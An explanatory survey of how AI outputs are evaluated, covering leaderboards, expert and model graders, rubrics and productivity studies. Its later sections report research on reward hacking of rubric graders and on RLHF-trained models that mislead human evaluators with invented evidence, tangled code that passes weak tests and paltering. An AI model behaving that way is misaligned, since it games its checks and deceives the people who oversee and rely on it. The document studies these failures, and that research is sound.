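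Companies can also influence a public leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises how Chatbot Arena treated different developers. According to the summary in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), some companies privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best-scoring one. This again inflates the winner's score. If ten variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring one will score about 15 points too high on average. People can also vote dishonestly to raise a model's ranking.

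### Experts and professional work

In OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals grade work in their own fields, unlike visitors to a public site, who ask whatever they like and may know little about the subject. People with an average of 14 years' experience built its 1,320 tasks from their own work in 44 occupations. One task is to produce a stage plan for a touring band, with every microphone and monitor labelled.

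OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. To grade work on these, experts in the relevant occupation read the request and its source files, then rank unlabelled pieces of work by AI models and a human professional. Unlike win rates on Chatbot Arena, which only compare models with each other, these win rates compare models with a professional, so a model that wins half the time is doing about as well as a professional on these tasks. This assumes that the professional did the job well and that the graders can see the flaws in both versions.

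Blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Presentation also mattered to the experts. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its documents for formatting errors and other mistakes, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. However, good layout is part of the job when making a slide deck for a client.

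In the 2025 results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. In OpenAI's updated results, the best model's rate is roughly 74%. OpenAI now also uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, which has longer assignments. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than the previous version of the model, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

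A win rate doesn't show how bad the losses were, so OpenAI asked other experts to review a sample of tasks on which GPT-5 had lost. They most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm. In another 23% of ratings, the second expert disagreed with the first and preferred GPT-5's work.

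Expert grading is also slow. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a piece of work the first time they graded a task, compared with 404 minutes to do the task themselves. At that speed, the 780 comparisons needed to tell 55% from 50% would take about 1,400 hours. Checking also uses up most of the time a model saves. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than a professional, but if a professional reviews each result and redoes the ones that are judged worse than human work, the whole process is only 1.12 times faster than working without the model.

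### Agreement and correctness

In GDPval, pairs of experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one chose a tie and the other a win or a loss. Experts who graded at random would agree about half the time if wins and losses were equally common and ties were rare.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance. If p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance, then

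$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two evaluators agree on 80% of answers and each approves 70%. By chance, they would both approve 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of answers and both reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 58%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

An agreement rate of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often each evaluator approves answers. If each approves half the answers, kappa is 0.6. If each approves 90%, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is about −0.1, and the two evaluators never reject the same answer. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa less suitable for GDPval because its grades have an order, from loss to tie to win. Weighted kappa accounts for this order by giving partial credit for near misses, as their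 own measure does.

Even a high kappa doesn't show that evaluators are right. Suppose that every comparison has a correct answer and that two evaluators each find it with probability p, making errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An agreement of 71% is equally consistent with an accuracy of 82% or 18%, because swapping p and 1 − p leaves the formula unchanged. We normally assume the higher figure because we believe experts do better than a coin toss, but the agreement provides no evidence for this.

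Evaluators can also agree because they share a mistake. Suppose two evaluators grade 100 medical answers, 40 of which contain a serious error. In 20 of those, the error is an invented statistic that neither evaluator looks up. Both evaluators approve these 20 answers and the 60 good ones, and reject the other 20. They agree on every answer, so their kappa is 1, but their false positive rate, the share of bad answers they accept, is 50%.

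Only checking the statistics against an independent source can reveal this error. More discussion between the evaluators, or clearer instructions, may make them more consistent without making them more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that when language models were the evaluators, clarifying their grading criteria without reference to correct grades made them agree more with each other but not with people.

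### Rubrics

A *rubric* replaces one overall judgement with a list of criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the score as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k \, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k| (1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

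where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. An answer earns credit for including what it should and for avoiding faults.

As an illustration, take a rubric for the laser-surgery question with these criteria:

- warns about dry eyes (5 points);
- asks whether the patient's prescription is stable (3 points);
- compares costs (2 points);
- promises perfect vision (−6 points).

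An answer that covers dry eyes and costs without promising perfect vision scores 13/16 (0.81). An answer that covers all three topics but promises perfect vision scores 10/16 (0.63). A blank page scores 6/16 (0.38) because it contains no such promise.

Rubrics divide grading into smaller judgements and make the grade easier to explain. Using a rubric means assuming that its author thought of everything important and that the weighted points add up to overall quality. An answer that invents a success rate for the surgery would lose no points under this rubric, because no criterion covers it.

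HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, applies this method to 5,000 health conversations, with a rubric that physicians wrote for each one. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* does the same for finance and law, with 10 to 30 criteria per question. Other experts reviewed its criteria and agreed 93.9% of the time that they were clear and valid. But when two experts judged whether an answer met a criterion, they agreed only 79.6% of the time. People can accept a criterion such as "explains the tax risk" and still disagree about how much explanation is enough.

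The rule for combining criteria can change the result a lot. A system that meets each of 20 criteria 90% of the time, independently, has an average score of 90% but meets all 20 only 12% of the time. Similarly, The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. The average matters more when a report may still help its reader despite missing one useful comparison, and the share of tasks meeting every criterion matters more when a single error, such as a wrong dose, could make the report unhelpful.

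### Language models as graders

People rarely apply all of these criteria themselves. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, so grading a single model takes tens of thousands of judgements if each rubric has around ten items. Developers therefore give the question, the answer and the rubric to a language model, which marks each criterion and may explain its decision.

Researchers test an automated grader by having it and human experts grade the same answers, then checking whether it agrees with the experts as often as they agree with each other. In Scale AI's benchmark, the model o4-mini agreed with experts on 80.2% of judgements, about the same rate Scale AI found between experts. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between experts. Judging a whole piece of work is harder than deciding whether it meets one criterion.

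An average agreement rate can hide errors that favour particular systems. The GDPval grader, which OpenAI built from GPT-5, agreed less with experts on work from OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. The grader agreed with experts, and experts with each other, most often on weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. Agreement measured on weak models may therefore overstate how reliably strong ones can be graded.

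Using graders from different companies can reduce this favouritism. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes panels of three models for AA-Briefcase, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A single model makes each judgement, and each model makes an equal share of them. But models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three small models from the same three companies agreed with each other on 72% to 77% of GDPval comparisons. This shows that they were fairly consistent, but not that experts would have agreed with them.

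A grader can also lack the information it needs. The models that apply AA-Briefcase's rubrics see the submitted work but not the files it cites. They are told to check that a citation is present, specific and well formed, so an invented citation in the right format could pass. Artificial Analysis also runs a test on legal work that checks each submission against its source documents and gives no credit if the submission contains a material invention.

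Model graders now produce many of the published rankings. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses OpenAI's 220 public tasks but replaces the expert graders with a panel of models. In late November 2026, the top three were Claude Opus 5.5 with 1866 points, Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating had a margin of error of about 26 points, so their order could easily be different. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means winning only 51% of comparisons. On the previous version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but even that gap corresponds to Sol winning only 56% of the time.

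### Training against a rubric

An automated grader is cheap enough to supply the score in reinforcement learning. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions to test the effects. A weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, applied the rubrics in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, applied them in others. The researchers then checked the grades with a panel of three stronger models that were not used in training.

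With the weak grader, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. At the first check on the medical questions, the three panel members unanimously rejected 39% of these. By the end, they unanimously rejected 65%. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

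Both graders made similar mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer never stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the required claim. For example, a medical answer that named only two symptoms might earn full marks on a criterion that required three.

The stronger grader did not fix problems in the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues used it to train a model on medical questions, then asked the panel to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when judging with the rubric, but the same kinds of judge preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

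This is probably because it is much easier for a rubric's author to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should include. HealthBench was more balanced, at 76.1%. A model trained on such rubrics can gain points by adding claims, and its answers did become longer and contain more false claims. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the weights, and they ran each main experiment only once.

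*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in a separate medical experiment, averaged over three training runs. When judging without the rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in nearly all pairs.

During training, developers can check whether a model is learning to get higher scores without giving better answers by having a stronger model from a different family regrade its answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps, on questions unlike those used in training, and looks for a growing gap between the two graders' scores. A grader that always scores a little too high produces a constant gap, so a growing gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the grader.

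The judges in these comparisons were language models, and human readers might choose differently. On Compar:IA, people tended to vote for longer answers, so they might prefer a trained model's longer answers even when those contain more false claims.

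## How well do expert judgements predict what happens in the world?

Two graders can agree about a proposal without knowing what would happen if someone carried it out. To test their judgements, researchers have to record them, have someone carry out the proposal, and compare the judgements with the results. This is much more work than grading, since reading a research idea takes minutes and testing it can take weeks.

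### Research ideas before and after the experiments

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether AI-generated ideas that experts had scored higher than human ones led to better research on language models. The same researchers had run the earlier study, in which experts scored written ideas without knowing which came from human researchers and which came from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

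Forty-three researchers each carried out one idea, 19 of them a human idea and 24 an AI idea. Each chose familiar topics and then received a random idea on one of them, without learning its source. They had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe the results in a four-page paper, which took an average of 103 hours. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

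The first group of reviewers had to predict whether each method would work, while the second could see whether it had beaten existing methods. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

| Score | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
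| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The effectiveness scores of AI ideas fell by 1.88 points, and those of human ideas fell by 0.05. The difference between these drops, 1.83 points, is statistically significant (p = 0.003). After the experiments, human ideas scored 0.66 points higher than AI ideas, but this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

These results are compatible because the difference in drops adds together two separate leads:

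$$\underbrace{1.83}_{\text{difference in drops}} = \underbrace{1.17}_{\text{AI lead before}} + \underbrace{0.66}_{\text{human lead after}}$$

Nearly two-thirds of the difference is the initial lead that AI ideas later lost. The study is therefore good evidence that the first reviewers overrated AI ideas relative to human ones, but only weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

Si and colleagues give another explanation, which is that comparing each idea with itself removes the variation in quality between ideas. This works only if ideas that score well before the experiments also tend to score well afterwards. If scores vary equally in both rounds, with variance σ² and correlation r, then

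$$\text{Var}(\text{after} - \text{before}) = 2\sigma^2(1 - r)$$

If the first and second scores each have variance σ² and their correlation is r, the difference between them has a variance below σ² only when r is above 0.5. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas. Subtracting the first score therefore probably added noise, and the difference in drops between the two groups was significant because it was so large.

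Human ideas score significantly higher than machine-generated ones on effectiveness, excitement, soundness and overall quality only if each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence. The four or so reviews of one paper aren't independent, because all of its reviewers are likely to give low scores if the experiment fails. Averaging the reviews of each paper leaves 43 data points and no significant difference on any measure. Si and colleagues report both analyses and conclude that the study was too small to confirm a difference in final quality.

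The low correlations also mean that the first scores did little to identify the ideas that would work. For effectiveness, where the correlation was 0.17, they accounted for only about 3% of the variation in later scores. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was −0.32, so proposals with higher scores tended to lead to papers with lower ones. These figures are very uncertain because there were only 24 AI ideas. The true correlation for effectiveness could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Random disagreement among reviewers also pulls correlations towards zero, so the experts may have had some skill that the study could not detect.

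The written reviews may explain why the AI ideas' scores fell so far. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the experiments would succeed. Once results were available, reviewers criticised weak performance, missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing costs. Human ideas also lost 0.63 points overall while their other scores barely changed, so reviewers may have held finished papers to a higher standard than proposals.

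Some AI proposals also promised impractical work. One planned to have native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, which was a major reason for its high excitement scores. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer then complained that nobody had checked the answers by hand. Researchers dropped the planned human evaluation from six AI ideas, including this one, and from no human ideas. However, when Si and colleagues left those six out, scores for AI ideas still fell significantly more than scores for human ideas. Selection for high scores, as in the earlier example of the best of 100 candidates, doesn't explain the drop either, because participants received their ideas at random.

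The ideas were all about new ways of prompting language models, and newer models may propose better ideas. But the weak correlations for human ideas suggest that reviewers would still struggle to predict which proposals will work. A larger study would give a clearer answer, but these 43 projects alone took about 4,400 hours.

The "outcome" in this study is a review score. Reviewers of a finished paper know much more than reviewers of a proposal, but they can still share a mistaken view of what good research looks like. Their scores also don't measure whether anyone later used the method.

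### Original authors as judges

Reviews of finished papers are noisy too. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees review the same set of that year's submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites these experiments as a reason to find better-informed judges.

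In one study, AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a certain kind of model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers, after months of work on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

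They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done nearly all the engineering without help and run hundreds of experiments, but they drew conclusions that their evidence didn't support. One agent tested a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Someone who had never worked on the problem might not have known how many other signals there were to try.

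The original authors may have been biased judges, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two papers is also a very small sample, although a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews so that other experts can check them.

Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues also asked twelve collaborators to predict what would happen. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical errors wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix. The median forecast was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would get at least a "weak accept". Both papers were rejected, but that can't show whether the forecast was too high, because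 if each paper had a 30% chance and the results were independent, both would be rejected 49% of the time.

### Code that passes tests and code that people would use

A program can pass its tests and still be useless, as GenProg's patches showed, even though pass-or-fail tests seem to give a firmer result than a review. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has studied how often this happens with code from language models.

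In METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR examined 15 of the agent's submissions, four of which had passed, and judged none usable without changes. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time a person had needed to complete an average task from scratch, so the code was still useful as a draft.

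METR's staff made these judgements, and the projects' maintainers, who decide what code goes in, might have been more lenient. In a March follow-up, METR (2026) asked four maintainers whether they would accept or send back each of 296 changes proposed by five AI models, without telling them who had written each one. The changes were fixes for 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real faults in open-source projects.

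The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. On average, they rated the human fixes as 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections may have been close calls. METR adjusted the AI scores by dividing them by the 68% approval rate. If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

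After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below their test score. About half of the AI changes that passed the tests would still have been rejected. Some had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the original problem.

The adjustment makes the exact size of the gap uncertain. With only 47 human fixes, the 68% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's published intervals don't include. A model with 34% of its attempts accepted would get an adjusted score of 62% if the true rate were 55%, and 42% if it were 81%.

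There are other reasons not to read the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Human developers usually revise their code after a review, but the models had only one attempt. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write more acceptable code. The maintainers' decisions were also hypothetical, so nobody put the code into use to see whether it caused problems.

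### Developers' sense of their own speed

If code from a model needs many corrections, using it could take longer than writing the code by hand. A randomised trial by METR tested whether developers notice when this happens (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

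The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their time after each task and, at the end of the study, estimated how much AI had helped.

The developers had expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction in time and machine-learning researchers 38%.

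The slowdown was calculated from times the developers reported, so their overall impression was inconsistent with their own records. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

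Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from this result. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were large and had strict standards. AI might save time for someone starting a small program or working on unfamiliar code.

METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the time taken by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new developers. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

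But the trial became unreliable because developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than in the first trial, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much.

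Surveys avoid this problem, but they rely on people judging their own work, which is difficult. In a May survey, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The earlier date falls within the first trial, in which AI slowed developers down. The estimates don't directly contradict the trial, because the respondents were different people and the value of work differs from its speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR thinks this may be because they knew about earlier gaps between perceived and actual productivity.

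### More code but few more releases

Even if AI helps developers write code faster, the extra code may not become software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

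Developers who adopted all three generations of coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made an estimated 180% more *commits* (recorded sets of changes to code). By the same estimate, they worked on 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (packaged versions of a program). Someone judging the tools by commits would therefore greatly overestimate how much finished software the tools produced.

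Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI produces code quickly but people still have to review and release it. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If X is the amount of code, H is human effort and the two have equal weight, output Y is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

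The equal weights are only for illustration. If X and H both start at 1, multiplying the code by 2.8 without adding human effort raises output by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

The team also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and we can't tell which from the data. The study leaves out most software that companies write for themselves.

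The developers chose when to adopt AI, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised trial. Some may have adopted it just as they became busier. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

### Medical advice in use

Whether medical advice helps also depends on what the person who asked for it does with it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. The researchers tested whether using these models helps ordinary people decide what to do about an illness.

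The study used ten written medical scenarios and had 1,298 participants in the UK, who had to identify the condition and choose a course of action. It randomly assigned them to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or a source of their own choice. In its summary, the team said that the chatbots gave inaccurate and inconsistent answers, and that people were better off with online searches or their own judgement.

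Part of the problem was that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, as the researchers found when they read 30 of the conversations. An exam question already includes the relevant symptoms, so exam scores don't measure whether a model can get them from someone who doesn't know what matters. The models also sometimes gave misleading information. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

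Bean and colleagues' study was closer to real use than an exam is, but its participants weren't ill and nobody acted on their decisions. The other studies didn't measure the final outcome either, as the table shows.

| Study | What people or tests judged first | What researchers then observed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Written research ideas | Reviews of the finished experiments | Whether the methods prove useful to others |
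| Kirgis and colleagues | Agents' chances of producing good research, before the runs | Original authors' grades for the papers | Whether other experts would agree with the grades |
| METR, August 2025 | Whether code passed tests | METR's view of whether it was usable | Whether maintainers would accept it |
| METR, March 2026 | Whether code passed tests | Maintainers' hypothetical decisions | Whether it would work well in use |
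| Becker and colleagues | Time saved by using AI | Time reported for each task | The long-term value of the work |
| Demirer and colleagues | Amount of coding activity | Releases and use of new apps | Whether the software helped its users |
| Bean and colleagues | Models' medical knowledge, in exams | People's decisions in written scenarios | Effects on patients' health |

To measure effects on health, a trial would have to give advice to real patients and follow them afterwards, and it would need many patients if the outcome were rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of patients have a serious complication after ordinary advice about eye surgery, and that a model's advice would reduce this to 1.5%. The trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. A trial that compared patients' eyesight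 and costs over ten years would finish long after newer models had replaced the one it tested.

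## What happens to human judgement when systems are trained to win it?

Real-world trials are usually too slow and expensive to use for training, so developers often train models on people's approval instead. Approval depends partly on how good a solution is and partly on how good it looks, and training can improve either.

### How approval can rise without quality

In a hypothetical example, a system produces 100 solutions, 30 of them good. Evaluators accept 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, so 41 pass and 66% of those are good. Training then makes the bad solutions more convincing, so evaluators accept 40% of them. Now 55 pass, but only 49% of those are good.

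The approval rate has risen from 41% to 55%, which looks like progress. The last row of the table shows that real progress could have produced the same rise.

| | Good solutions | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Approval rate | Share of accepted solutions that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 27 | 14 | 41% | 66% |
| Bad solutions become more convincing | 30 | 27 | 28 | 55% | 49% |
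| More solutions become good | 50 | 45 | 10 | 55% | 82% |

A developer can't distinguish the last two rows by approval rate alone. They also need some solutions whose quality they know from another source.

Which row training leads to depends on what the model can do. In this example, turning a bad solution into a good one raises its chance of approval from 20% to 90%, while only making the bad solution more convincing raises that chance to 40%. Training therefore favours real improvement if the model can achieve it. If the problem is too hard, or the model lacks the information to solve it, being more convincing may be the only way left to score higher. The same can happen when evaluators see only part of what an agent did, because mistakes in the rest don't lower its score, and none of this requires any intention to deceive.

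### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words and word fragments), and readers with no time limit had already determined the correct answers. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem. Problems had an average of 34 tests.

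The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They used three different rewards:

- for reading, a reward model that imitated people's judgements of arguments about passages like these;
- also for reading, a reward model that learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena votes;
- for programming, a point for passing the two easiest tests.

The programming reward was modelled on evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

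People then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
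|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, which the paper's abstract gives as percentages. The relative increases are both about 60%. The researchers calculated these rates only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from the model failing on different problems. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

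Evaluators did not put less effort into checking the trained model's output. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The errors were harder to see after training. Before training, the reading model sometimes defended one answer and then switched to the other, or invented evidence unrelated to its choice. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more plausible. The programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators had to rely on their tests, and wrong programs could pass all of them. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

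### A dispute over the training setup

Other researchers who had planned to build on this work examined its code and concluded that the setup had pushed the models towards persuasion. In the reading task, the reward models never received the passage, so they could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check whether it was right. The model in training received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. The critics had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it classified 86% to 89% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

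The critics first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because it accepts longer texts. They also changed the instructions, for example asking the model to reason before answering. Accuracy now rose to about 70%, compared with about 50% in the original setup.

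To separate the effects of these changes, the critics kept the new model and instructions but shortened the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on the full passages. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which means the new model or instructions were enough to remove that decline.

The critics reran only the reading task with the general reward, and they didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They found that the programming setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. They didn't rerun the programming training, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

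The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They said they had withheld the passage to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article for every answer. They added that popular training software often shortens texts, and that they had never instructed the models to deceive anyone. The critics objected that the paper didn't mention these choices and described its training as standard.

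Both sides accept that training on flawed approval can teach a model to mislead people, but they disagree about how much ordinary RLHF does this. The reading experiment is weak evidence on that question because the model could rarely work out the right answer. It is better evidence about work that nobody can check, because the reward model couldn't see the passage, just as a person rating advice on eye surgery can't see the outcome.

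In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, a much larger share than before. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading someone with true statements).

### Over-optimisation of a reward model

A reward model can add its own errors to those of the people whose judgements it imitates. *Over-optimisation* happens when training continues to raise the reward model's score after true quality has stopped improving. In the classic pattern, quality improves at first and then falls while the score keeps rising.

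Measuring this with people would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models to score highly on those smaller models.

They measured how far optimisation had moved a model from its starting point by d, the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the system generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the true score is approximately

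$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α describes the initial improvement and β describes how quickly errors cancel it out. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces d inside the brackets. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks when the chosen answer is the best of about 150, then declines as the number of answers grows.

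| Distance d | Number of answers to choose from | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0 |

In the earlier best-of-100 example, the errors were independent and normally distributed, and searching harder still improved the winner, so errors of that kind can't explain this decline. Gao and colleagues conclude that the reward models must have had errors of another kind. One likely source is that training produces answers unlike those the reward models learned from.

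Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar decline in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and correcting for answer length didn't prevent it.

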